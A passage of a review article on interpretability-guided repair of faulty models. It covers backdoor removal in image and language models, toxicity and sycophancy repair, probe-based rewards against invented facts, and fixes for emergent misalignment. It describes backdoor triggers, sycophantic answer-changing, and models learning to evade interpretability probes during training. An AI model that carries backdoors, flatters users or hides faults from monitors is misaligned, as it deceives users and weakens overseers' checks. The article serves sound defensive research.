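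Sun and colleagues tested the methods against three kinds of trigger on three networks. Each cell below gives the average relative change in attack success, followed by the average relative change in clean accuracy:

| Method | VGG13, small images | ResNet-18, traffic signs | VGG16, ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | −97.9% / −5.8% | −94.4% / −4.3% | −0.8% / −2.2% |
| INNER | −90.4% / −8.0% | −89.3% / +4.7% | −80.5% / −5.1% |
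| Adversarial unlearning | −70.2% / −15.3% | −97.0% / −32.4% | −72.2% / +4.4% |
| SHARPEN | −98.7% / −1.0% | −100.0% / +4.7% | −91.9% / −5.3% |

SHARPEN did best overall and took about 80 seconds per repair, while INNER took about eight minutes. The comparison also shows that location matters when a repair may change only a few neurons. In VGG13, attack success fell by 99.1% when the search adjusted the top-ranked neurons and by 0.5% when it adjusted the same number of random neurons. Attack success barely changed when the search adjusted the lowest-ranked neurons.

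That doesn't establish that changing only a few neurons is a good idea. Sun and colleagues didn't compare their method with ordinary fine-tuning on triggered images with correct labels, though the 1,000 images they used to repair each model were enough to try it. The suspicion score also requires a clean copy of the model. In their case study, this copy is the network before the attack, and a developer who had it could use it instead of repairing the attacked one.

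*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 repair methods, including CARE, under the same conditions. Methods that retrained the whole model improved accuracy more and corrected more errors than methods that changed selected neurons. The study covered ordinary wrong predictions and excluded backdoors. Neuron-level repair may work better on backdoors, because a planted trigger is a single narrow fault and ordinary mistakes have many causes.

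None of these scores shows how a backdoor works. A high Shapley difference means that a neuron's contribution changed after the attack, but the developer still doesn't know what the neuron responds to or how it alters the answer. Sun and colleagues show heatmaps in which one channel responds to the main object in the photograph in the clean network, but much more weakly in the backdoored one. These heatmaps hint at what the attack damaged, but the repair doesn't use them.

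### Editing one layer with one pair of images

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* uses the lookup-table edit from the snow and ROME experiments. The developer needs one image with the trigger, which supplies the key, and the same image without it, which supplies the value. The network already handles the clean image correctly, so the edit only has to redirect the trigger to that existing response.

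To decide which layer to edit, the method moves gradually from the triggered image x̃ to the clean image x and measures how much each feature i in layer l contributes to the change in the output:

Mᵢ = (fₗ(x)ᵢ − fₗ(x̃)ᵢ) × average slope of the output with respect to feature i along the way

These contributions add up to the same total, f(x) − f(x̃), in every layer, so the total can't show which layer to edit. The method therefore combines the contributions with C⁻¹k\*, the direction in which the edit can change the weights, and picks the layer with the largest result. After each round of editing, it recalculates the contributions and may move to another layer. It stops when the two images produce nearly the same output or when clean accuracy has fallen too far.

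The results for ResNet-18 on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, were as follows, with attack success first and clean accuracy second:

| Repair | Image pairs or clean images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.9% / 93.7% | 87.2% / 69.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 73.1% / 90.8% | 79.9% / 66.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 13.2% / 91.6% | 21.9% / 68.4% |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 6.3% / 92.5% | 8.7% / 67.2% |
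| Edit, always the last layer | 1 | 2.6% / 92.9% | 3.0% / 67.9% |
| Edit, layer chosen by attribution | 1 | 1.3% / 93.7% | 1.6% / 66.8% |
| Edit, layer chosen by attribution | 20 | 0.3% / 93.6% | 0.1% / 68.8% |

Most of the advantage over fine-tuning comes from the kind of edit. The fixed-layer edit and the fine-tuning baseline both changed only the last convolutional layer, but with one example the edit left 2.6% attack success on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuning left 73.1%. Choosing the layer by attribution roughly halved the remaining attack success. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* reports in its supplement that the choice of layer mattered more with a different trigger. In that test, choosing the layer by attribution lowered attack success from 15.2% to 6.2% on ImageNet and from 4.5% to 0.7% on CIFAR-10.

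The researchers also tested the attribution score directly by editing each layer of 12 networks in turn. The score had picked the best layer to edit in nine of them. It was a better guide to where to edit than causal tracing was for facts, probably because it estimates what an edit would achieve. Like the rankings, it identifies where to intervene but doesn't explain how the backdoor works.

The baselines were weak. Nobody fine-tuned the whole network, and one or 20 images is very little for a method that learns from examples. In the supplement's Waterbirds test, Group DRO reached 63.6% on the worst group, while Kirichenko and colleagues list 91.4%. The networks differ (ResNet-34 and ResNet-50), but the size of the gap suggests that the rival methods could have done better. These results suggest that the edit wins when the developer has one triggered image, can clean it by hand, and can't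 make more.

### Replacing modules in a small language model

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, tried to explain a backdoor, not just rank the model's parts. They studied a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that produced toxic text after a trigger phrase. They measured attack success as the average probability that the output was toxic, as estimated by a toxicity classifier. This average began at 0.29, so the backdoor was weak from the start.

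The researchers replaced the output of each attention and MLP module with its average. The MLPs in the early layers mattered most. Replacing the output of the layer 3 MLP lowered attack success to 0.13, and doing so in layers 2 and 3 together lowered it to 0.12. Replacing the outputs of the modules in the first layer left the model unable to write coherently.

They then checked the explanation by building substitutes for the two MLPs. Each substitute keeps only two directions a₁ and a₂, the ones along which the module's activations vary most:

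f(h) = σ₁(a₁·h)a₁ + σ₂(a₂·h)a₂

Here h is the vector entering the module, and the researchers choose the two numbers σ₁ and σ₂. One setting raised attack success from 0.12 to 0.19, so the substitutes restored part of the backdoor, while another lowered it to 0.07. Being able to strengthen and weaken a fault by changing a few numbers is better evidence of understanding than a high score, but the explanation is incomplete because no setting restored attack success to the full 0.29. The repair was also incomplete, and it raised the model's error on its validation text from 3.25 to 3.34.

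Another experiment weakens the case for localization. Lamparth and Reuel froze one MLP while the model trained on the poisoned data, to see whether this would keep the backdoor from forming. Freezing the MLP in layer 2 cut attack success to 0.14. Freezing the one in layer 13, 16 or 22 worked as well or slightly better, although averaging out modules that late in the backdoored model had made no significant difference. A backdoor's location after training therefore doesn't determine where to block it during training. Lamparth and Reuel did not compare their replacement with fine-tuning the backdoored model.

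### A direction that overlaps with refusal

Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, needs no training. At each layer, it treats the difference between the average activations on triggered and ordinary prompts as a backdoor direction and removes that direction from the weights.

Plain projection removed most of the backdoor but made the model less safe. In a test on Gemma, attack success fell to 5.5%, while the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by 14 percentage points. Kim and colleagues traced this to an overlap between b and the directions that lead the model to refuse such requests. They therefore estimated four refusal directions, collected them in a matrix R, and removed the backdoor using only the part of b at right angles to all four:

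W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖², where u = b − RRᵀb

In the earlier example, b = (0.6, 0.8), the layer output is (3, 1), and the first number measures refusal. Plain projection gives (1.44, −1.08), which cuts the refusal part from 3 to 1.44. With u = (0, 0.8), the new formula gives (3, −2.25). This output also has no component along b, since 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 2.25 = 0, but its refusal part is still 3. NEEDLE edits the layers in order and corrects any drift in refusal caused by earlier edits. In the same test, it left attack success at 3% and raised harmful answers by 5.8 points.

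Overwrite fine-tuning is the natural baseline because it uses the same knowledge of the trigger. For each backdoor, the table averages over two kinds of trigger. The last two columns average over all six attacks. "Shift" is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-word probabilities have moved on clean prompts (0 means no change).

| Model and repair | Insults | Refusals | Inserted code | Harmful answers | Shift |
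|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NEEDLE | 1.8% | 3.3% | 0% | +4.0 points | 0.03 |
| Gemma, overwrite fine-tuning | 0% | 0.5% | 87.8% | +6.0 points | 0.50 |
| Qwen, NEEDLE | 1.5% | 13.5% | 0% | −3.7 points | 0.11 |
| Qwen, overwrite fine-tuning | 0.5% | 0.5% | 87.8% | +3.4 points | 0.55 |

NEEDLE has a lower average attack success rate than overwrite fine-tuning only because of the code backdoors. The comparison on code backdoors was uneven because NEEDLE computed its direction from coding prompts, while fine-tuning used general instructions from Alpaca. Fine-tuning on triggered coding prompts might have matched NEEDLE. On the other two behaviours, fine-tuning removed the backdoor at least as well as NEEDLE, and clearly better for refusals in Qwen.

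NEEDLE's stronger advantage is its smaller side effects. It changed the model's ordinary output far less than fine-tuning did, although some of the shift from fine-tuning may be a harmless change of style. On the refusal backdoors, overwrite fine-tuning raised harmful answers by 12 to 19 points, while NEEDLE raised them by 2 to 9. General ability hardly changed under either method, falling by less than 1% with NEEDLE and rising slightly with fine-tuning.

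Among these repairs, the overlap with refusal is the clearest example of an explanation improving a repair. It explained a side effect that neither attack success nor clean accuracy would have revealed, and the researchers used it to work out how to change the edit. It also explains NEEDLE's worst results, since a backdoor that makes the model refuse is hard to separate from the refusals the method protects.

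Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of editing different layers of Gemma. The standard version, which edits layers 12 to 34, left one of the insult backdoors with a 3% attack success rate and reduced general ability by 0.2%. Editing all 34 layers removed the backdoor completely and led to fewer harmful answers, but reduced general ability by 4.1%. Choosing the layers therefore mainly limited the damage to general ability and did not help remove the backdoor.

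### Unknown triggers and larger models

NEEDLE and overwrite fine-tuning both assume that somebody has already found the trigger. A developer who knows the trigger could also use a script to delete it from every prompt, but a filter for the exact phrase would miss altered versions. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* that altered versions of a trigger could also set off the backdoors they planted in two 7-billion-parameter models.

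DeCNIP doesn't need the trigger in advance. It searches for tokens that make the model process a harmful request as if it were benign, identifies the neurons these tokens activate, and prunes them. In its developers' tests on six open language models, it reduced attack success by more than 95% in relative terms, kept 97% of performance on normal benchmarks on average, and beat seven other defences. It changed only 0.1% of the neurons, while fine-pruning had to delete most of a layer. If the result holds up, it is the best evidence so far that locating neurons can work in large language models, and it covers the realistic situation in which a developer suspects a backdoor but has no example of it.

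Repair methods developed on small networks have worked less well on larger ones. CARE almost eliminated backdoors in VGG13 and ResNet-18 but had almost no effect in VGG16, after more than 11 hours of computation. You et al. found that the methods they compared became less effective on more complex models. Sun et al. say the computation needed to estimate Shapley values is an obstacle to using SHARPEN on large language models. The approaches that have worked on large language models, using directions and searching for trigger-like tokens, were designed for language models.

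These successes concern backdoors that researchers planted themselves, mostly with short, fixed triggers and easily recognised outputs. Faults that arise naturally may not have such simple triggers or outputs. Insults and stock refusals are also easier to count than subtle political slant, which Lamparth and Reuel mention as a harder case. Developers would have trouble measuring the attack success of a backdoor that produced such a slant, whichever repair they used.

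## Toxic, sycophantic and invented answers: training guided by internal evidence

Abusive replies, flattery and invented facts have no trigger that a developer can delete. They appear in answers to many kinds of prompt, and the right answer differs each time, so repairs usually still involve training the model on examples. Developers can use internal evidence to help trace a fault to particular training examples, to choose which weights the training may change, or to provide the score that the training is meant to raise. When a method trains only selected parts of a model, the obvious control is to train a random selection of the same size.

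### A new layer at every step

In *IRepair*, Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues (2025) borrowed an idea from software engineering, which is to find the faulty part of a program before rewriting anything. They repaired two versions of GPT-2 and one of GPT-Neo, with 800 million to 1.6 billion parameters, using 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations.

At each training step, IRepair first measures the model's error L on a few toxic continuations and gives every layer b a sensitivity score:

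S_b = √(Σ (∂L/∂w)²), summed over the weights w in layer b

A layer with only two weights and slopes of 3 and 4 would score 5. In the layer with the highest score, small changes to the weights do most to alter the probability of the toxic text. IRepair freezes all the other layers and trains that one for a single step on

loss = 0.5 × (error on the harmless continuations) + KL divergence from the original model

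The second term penalises drift. IRepair computes it on text that the original model generated without a prompt and that the researchers then cleared of toxic passages. IRepair may select a different layer for the next batch of examples.

The closest baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains all the weights on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. It compares the model's probabilities p with the original model's probabilities p₀:

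loss = −log σ(β[log p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)])

Here y⁺ is the harmless continuation, y⁻ is the toxic one, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises log p(y⁺) by 2 and lowers log p(y⁻) by 3, the bracket becomes 5, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.47. DPO therefore trains the model on the toxic text directly, whereas IRepair uses that text only to choose a layer.

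The table gives averages over the three models. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 17.1 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | 27.8 | 22.3 |
| The same, with a drift penalty | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| DPO | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| IRepair without the drift penalty | 8.0 | 18.6 |
| IRepair | 4.9 | 19.0 |
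| IRepair, least sensitive layer | 43.4 | 19.3 |
| IRepair, one fixed layer | 28.0 | 18.9 |

IRepair cut toxicity by 88.7%, compared with 61.8% for DPO, so Imtiaz and colleagues call it 43.6% more effective. It was also 46% less disruptive as measured by perplexity, which rose by 11% with IRepair and 20.3% with DPO.

The baselines might have done better with different settings. Fine-tuning with a drift penalty reduced toxicity to 5.2 in the larger GPT-2, close to IRepair's 4.7, but only from 40.9 to 37.9 in GPT-Neo. The two models are similar in size, so the settings are a likely cause of the difference. IRepair also trained with a learning rate 50 times that of DPO. The researchers tuned both rates on a small development set, and they argue that IRepair can take bigger steps because it changes so little of the model at a time.

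The last two rows show the effect of choosing different layers. Training the least sensitive layer at each step did not help. Training only the layer that was most sensitive at the start worked as well as the full method in the larger GPT-2, where one layer was clearly more sensitive than the rest. It barely helped in the other two models.

Neither row shows what choosing layers at random would have achieved. The least sensitive layer is the worst choice by IRepair's own measure, and the fixed version can't spread its changes over several layers. Imtiaz and colleagues did not try training a random layer at each step, which would have spread the changes without using internal evidence.

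### Cutting twelve connections

Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, cut connections between components of GPT-2 Small without changing its weights. Each attention head or MLP takes as input the sum of earlier components' outputs. A developer can remove one component's output from the input of a single later component and leave it in the input of all the others. GPT-2 Small has 11,611 such connections, or edges.

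To choose which edges to cut, the researchers gave each one a number w between 0 and 1. The reader then receives

w·v + (1 − w)·μ

where v is the component's real output and μ is either zero or its average output. Training adjusts only these numbers. It keeps the error low on ordinary web text, raises the error on toxic posts from the forum 4chan, and charges for every edge it cuts. At the end, each w is rounded to 0 or 1. The version that replaces outputs with zero cut 12 edges, and the version that uses averages cut 84.

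The fine-tuning baseline used the same two error terms but could change every weight. The first two columns below show the toxicity, from 0 to 1, of the model's continuations of toxic text. The last two show the model's error on ordinary text, alone and after a toxic passage.

| Method | All toxic prompts | Worst prompts | Ordinary text | Ordinary text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.26 | 4.62 |
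| Fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.24 | 7.40 |
| 12 edges cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.28 | 4.62 |
| 84 edges cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.18 | 4.52 |

Fine-tuning removed nearly all the toxicity, while the better of the two cuts removed less than half. But after a toxic passage, the fine-tuned model gave the correct next token roughly a sixteenth of the probability it had before fine-tuning. The model's low toxicity scores were also measured after toxic passages, so many of its replies may have been harmless only because they made little sense.

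Much of this damage comes from the objective, which trained the model to predict toxic text badly without giving it any good replies to toxic prompts to learn from. DPO, or plain fine-tuning on polite replies, would have been a fairer test of what training can do.

The main results don't include a run with random edges cut. Cutting twelve edges chosen at random from 11,611 would probably have done very little, since most connections in a network this size hardly matter on their own. Li and colleagues' method finds a useful cut, but they don't explain what the chosen edges do, which is the more interesting question.

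### Training the heads that give in

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied one form of it, in which a model answers a question correctly, the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model apologises and changes its answer. Meta's Llama-2-13B admitted to a mistake almost every time and changed 81% of its correct answers.

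The researchers looked for the attention heads responsible with path patching, a form of activation patching that holds the other heads fixed. They patched in each head's output from a run in which the user says "I do think that's right" and measured the change in

score for "Apologies" / (score for "Apologies" + score for "Yes")

About 4% of the attention heads had a noticeable effect. These heads put about three times as much attention weight on the user's challenge as other heads did (0.46 against 0.15). Replacing their outputs with average values, one head after another, reduced the rate of apologies from 100% to 18%.

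Pinpoint tuning then trains only the top heads (64 in Llama-2-13B) and freezes everything else. The training conversations show an assistant that stands by correct answers and admits to wrong ones. These are the results for Llama-2-13B, with general ability measured by reasoning questions (StrategyQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K):

| Trained part | Did not apologise for a correct answer | Kept the correct answer | Reasoning | Mathematics |
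|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 18.9% | 64.2% | 33.9% |
| All weights | 61.6% | 84.1% | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| 64 located heads | 71.9% | 86.7% | 65.3% | 35.5% |
| 64 random heads, average of five runs | 60.1% | 74.1% | – | – |
| LoRA | 70.0% | 79.7% | 66.0% | 37.9% |
| LoRA on the located heads | 86.3% | 86.2% | 66.7% | 36.9% |

Pinpoint tuning beat full fine-tuning on sycophancy, without the latter's side effects. The contrast was even sharper in other models, such as Mistral-7B, where full fine-tuning cut the reasoning score from 65.8% to 8.2% and pinpoint tuning raised it slightly. A drop that steep may mean the fully fine-tuned model no longer answered in the expected format.

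LoRA is the more instructive baseline because it doesn't require finding any heads. It preserved general ability at least as well as pinpoint tuning, so the damage came from fine-tuning all the weights freely, and a developer can avoid it by using LoRA. Pinpoint tuning's advantage over LoRA is 7 points on keeping correct answers.

Training the random heads gave 81% of the improvement in keeping correct answers that training the located heads gave. The model's accuracy before any challenge was 49.5% after training the random heads, while training the located heads lowered it from 49.0% to 47.0%. Locating the heads did help, and it made the result more consistent, since the random runs varied by several points. But most of the repair came from the training examples. Almost any 64 heads could learn from them, so, as with facts, training can change a behaviour through parts of the model that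 don't carry it.

The repair also transferred poorly, as both methods had mostly taught the model to handle one kind of challenge. One test used survey questions about philosophy, politics and language research, where a sycophantic model picks the answer that matches the user's stated view. The original Llama-2-13B agreed with the user 83.5% of the time, compared with 81.3% after pinpoint tuning and 80.7% after full fine-tuning.

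Another team, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), has since used pinpoint tuning as a baseline in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. They trained a model without using correct answers or studying its internals. For each question they sampled a group of answers, each with a guess at how the rest of the group would answer, and rewarded answers that were more common than the group had predicted. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure from the user 4% of the time, down from 23%. They found the method comparable to both pinpoint tuning and ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic conversations, though it needed far more computation than either. If so, pinpoint tuning can't have had a large lead over ordinary fine-tuning here.

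### Fifty refusals and a small set of neurons

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, looked for the weights that matter most for refusing and trained only those, a method they call SN-Tune. By "neuron" they mean a single row or column of any weight matrix, including those in the attention heads. A neuron N counts as a safety neuron if, for every harmful request x in a collection,

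‖h(x without N) − h(x)‖ ≥ ε

where h is the layer's output and ε is a fixed threshold. In other words, switching the neuron off must noticeably change how the layer processes every one of the requests. Fewer than 1% of the parameters pass this test, and most of them are in the attention parts of the layers.

Here the researchers ran a proper random control, at least for ablation. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, switching off the safety neurons raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 4.2% to 87.2%, while switching off the same number of random neurons raised it only to 6.0%. General ability fell by less than two points in both cases, so the located neurons do seem to be specialised.

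SN-Tune then trains them for one pass over 50 documents in which the model refuses harmful requests. The comparison was with Circ-Break, a method that trains the model to break off when it starts to produce harmful output. Circ-Break also works on internal representations, so neither method is blind. The figures below are average success rates for direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak:

| Model | No repair | Circ-Break | SN-Tune |
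|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 93.5% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 65.5% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 70.8% | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, base model | 100% | 92.5% | 13.5% |

SN-Tune took two to four minutes, compared with more than 20 for Circ-Break, and scores on knowledge and mathematics tests rose slightly. SN-Tune's lead is small in models that already follow instructions and very large in the base model, which had never learned to refuse.

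The main comparison omits the two baselines that would show whether finding the neurons helped: ordinary fine-tuning, or LoRA, on the same 50 documents, and training an equal number of random neurons. The ablation can't replace these baselines, because Chen and colleagues' heads also passed an ablation test, and training random heads still produced most of the repair. The tests of general ability also don't show whether the repaired models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, which is the most likely side effect of training only on refusals.

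A variant of the method depends on knowing what specific neurons do, so random neurons could not be substituted. Fine-tuning a safe model for an ordinary task can weaken its refusals, and Zhao and colleagues suspected this happens because some safety neurons also serve general abilities. They therefore trained only the safety neurons that don't. When they later fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on mathematics problems, its harmful score was 26 instead of 41.

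### Using features as a reward

Invented facts are harder to correct by example, because somebody has to check every claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to replace most of that checking with evidence from inside the model. They work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the result. The company has signed up well-known corporate customers and raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*.

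The idea is that a model's activations often indicate whether a claim is doubtful even when the model states it confidently. The researchers had Google's Gemma 3 12B write long factual answers, and they used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to check nearly five million claims in them. About 23% were unsupported. They then trained four probes on Gemma's activations to imitate Gemini's judgements. The system works as follows:

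1. One probe finds the checkable claims in an answer, such as names, dates and numbers.
2. A second probe estimates whether each claim is invented.
3. Gemma receives each flagged claim in a separate prompt and chooses to maintain, retract or correct it.
4. The last two probes score the retractions and corrections.

The probe's scores form part of the reward for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several responses and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by Gemma's judgements of whether the response is readable and specific.

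The main result is a 58% reduction in invented claims, but most of it comes from probes and corrections that operate while the model answers. Training alone accounts for only 10 of the 58 points. Correcting individual claims accounts for another 13. The other 35 come from the corrections' effect on the rest of the answer, because the model invents less once its own correction is in the context. Reaching 58% also requires generating 32 versions of each correction and using the probes to select the best one.

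Untrained Gemma is therefore the most important baseline. With the same probes monitoring it and the same corrections inserted into its answers, the reduction was roughly 31%. A developer who wants a repaired model that runs without the probes gets only the 10% reduction.

When Prasad and colleagues used the probes to choose the best of 256 corrections per claim, the chosen corrections succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those Gemma chose by rating its own corrections in words. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had judged every response. The $3,800 excludes the cost of the Gemini labels used to train the probes.

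Side effects were small. The model's score on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell by two points, and nine other benchmarks moved by one point or less. The model also made as many claims per answer as before, so it hadn't just become vague. However, Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades. The researchers checked samples by hand, but any systematic mistake in Gemini's judgement would count in the method's favour.

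The right control for this method would be to train Gemma in the same way with a reward from outside the model, such as a small classifier that reads only the text. The main results don't include this control. A random subset wouldn't be equivalent, because the method doesn't select parts of the model to train. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, made a similar comparison on a smaller scale. They generated five replies to each toxic comment with Gemma 3 1B and trained the model with DPO to prefer the least toxic reply to the most toxic one. In one version a text classifier ranked the replies, and in the other a probe did.

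The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 11% with the classifier and to 14% with the probe. The difference is three replies out of 100 in a single run. The classifier also had an advantage because it graded the final test. Still, the probe did no better than the classifier on toxicity, a fault that is plain from the text. Wehner and Fritz expected this and suggest using probes for faults that are hard to see in the output, such as dishonesty.

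### Can the model learn to fool the probe?

Training against a probe is also most worrying for these faults. If training penalises the probe's score, the fault may remain while the evidence for it shifts to directions that the probe doesn't measure, leaving the developer with a detector that no longer works. Critics have called training against a probe "the most forbidden technique". Wehner and Fritz cite one study in which models learned to evade simple linear probes during reinforcement learning, and another in which training with lie detectors produced either honesty or evasion, depending on the set-up.

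Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* acknowledges that simple versions of the method fail in this way. Goodfire therefore runs the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads text written by the model being trained. The trained model can't increase its reward just by changing its own activations, because the probes aren't applied to them during training. After training, the probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's.

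The drawback of this protection is that the reward can't distinguish an honest answer from a dishonest one in the same words, because the frozen copy sees only text. The method therefore loses the main attraction of using internals, which was reading the model's own state. The model could also learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy, just as models learn to exploit other automatic judges. Prasad and colleagues saw no sign of this but say that longer training might change the result.

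In a small toxicity experiment, toxic replies were easier to detect from the model's internals after training with probes than after training with a text classifier, which used no internals. Wehner and Fritz tested this by training new probes after the repair to separate toxic from harmless replies. The area under the ROC curve was 0.93 after training with one probe and 0.99 with ten, but only 0.77 after training with the text classifier. This is somewhat reassuring, but DPO used the probe only to rank finished replies. When the researchers instead added the probe's score directly to the training loss in ordinary fine-tuning, the probes they had trained against became slightly less accurate.

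Many safety researchers hope to use interpretability as an independent check on finished models, but even if a repair works, the tool that guided it is no longer independent of the model. Goodfire proposes using tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, during training and keeping slower, more flexible ones for the final test. It concedes that the plan is untested and that tools built on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts may fail together.

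## Unwanted side effects of fine-tuning: broad misalignment and weakened refusals

Fine-tuning can cause faults as well as repair them. A model trained for a narrow purpose may start to behave badly elsewhere, and one trained on answers people prefer may refuse fewer dangerous requests than before. The developer usually wants to remove the side effect without losing what the training taught. If she can rerun the training, she can also try to prevent the fault instead of repairing it afterwards.

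### How a narrow lesson spreads

In early 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests in which the assistant replied with insecure code. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice gave a list that began with robbing a bank.

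The OpenAI team looked for a cause by training an SAE with 2.1 million features and comparing the features' activity before and after the harmful fine-tuning. They steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest is active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

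Their explanation is that the model learns to imitate many kinds of character when it first trains on ordinary text. A villain is more likely to give bad advice than a helpful assistant is, so strengthening the villain character lowers the error on the training examples, but it also strengthens the villain's other habits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature brought misalignment nearly back to its normal rate.

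Yet the remedy Wang and colleagues propose is ordinary fine-tuning. They took the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps and about 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0.1%, because of one ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, worked almost as well, with a score of 0.5%.

The repair was less complete than it appears from those figures. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so unrelated good examples mainly stopped the misbehaviour from spreading beyond coding. Still, a developer who has noticed the problem and can collect a few hundred good answers hardly needs interpretability to fix it.

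The features were more useful for detecting the problem early. The toxic persona feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the tests still showed 0% misalignment. Misalignment appeared in the tests only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

### Blocking a concept during training

To write corrective examples, a developer has to know what has gone wrong. If a model behaves well whenever she tests it and badly only in real use, she may never find out. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant for this case. It has three steps:

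1. The developer looks for directions in the model's activations, using either an SAE or principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. She needs only the training data or the fine-tuned model's replies to ordinary chat prompts.
2. A person interprets the directions and marks the unwanted ones. In the insecure-code models, some of these were active on text about illegal activities, violence or secrets.
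3. The developer fine-tunes the model while projecting the marked directions out of its activations, and removes the projection afterwards.

If the projection turns an activation x into x′, the training signal loses the same direction d on its way back through the network:

∂L/∂x = g − (g·d)d, where g = ∂L/∂x′

Later layers therefore can't use the concept to reduce the error, and earlier layers get no training signal to strengthen it. SHIFT, the repair for the classifier of nurses and professors, uses the same idea but leaves its ablation in place.

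CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold without changing the training data, and the models still learned to write insecure code. PCA did better than SAEs here, reducing misalignment 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6-fold in Mistral-Small-24B. To test whether the projection simply made the models learn less, the researchers trained other models on fewer insecure examples. The CAFT models were much less misaligned than these models at the same level of insecure code. Directions chosen by a person also worked better than random or top-ranked ones, which means the interpretation made a difference.

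The team also built toy tasks in which a misleading cue points to the correct answer in every training example. In one, the model completes a sentence with a pronoun and has to follow the grammar instead of the stereotype for a profession. In another, it sees two multiple-choice questions on different topics and has to ignore one of them. The researchers tested the models on examples with the cue reversed. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and this time SAEs did better than PCA. CAFT failed when one question was about subject-verb agreement and the other was about pronouns, because the team had trouble finding separate features for two such similar concepts.

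None of these baselines used corrective examples, and the team concedes that they would probably work better against emergent misalignment. CAFT also requires a person to examine many directions, and the model may still learn the concept along a direction that the projection does not remove.

### Supplying the fault during training

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite treatment in 2025. Their method, preventative steering, adds the unwanted trait to the model's activations during training. The developer first computes a persona vector v, the difference between the average activations on answers with and without the trait. During fine-tuning she replaces the activation h at one layer by

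h̃ = h + εv

where ε sets the strength, and afterwards she stops adding the vector.

A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose the model predicts the bad training answers best when its activation extends 3 units along v, and it currently extends 1. Ordinary training pushes it up towards 3. If the developer adds 4 units, the total becomes 5, so training pushes the model's own contribution down towards −1. Once she removes the vector, the model shows less of the trait than it did at the start.

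Inoculation prompting does something similar with a prompt, so it needs no access to the model's internals. Two 2025 papers on the method share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Wichers and colleagues add a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case", while Tan and colleagues put the request in a system prompt. In both versions, the developer leaves the request out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the bad answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. But a system prompt such as "You write insecure code" can still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model.

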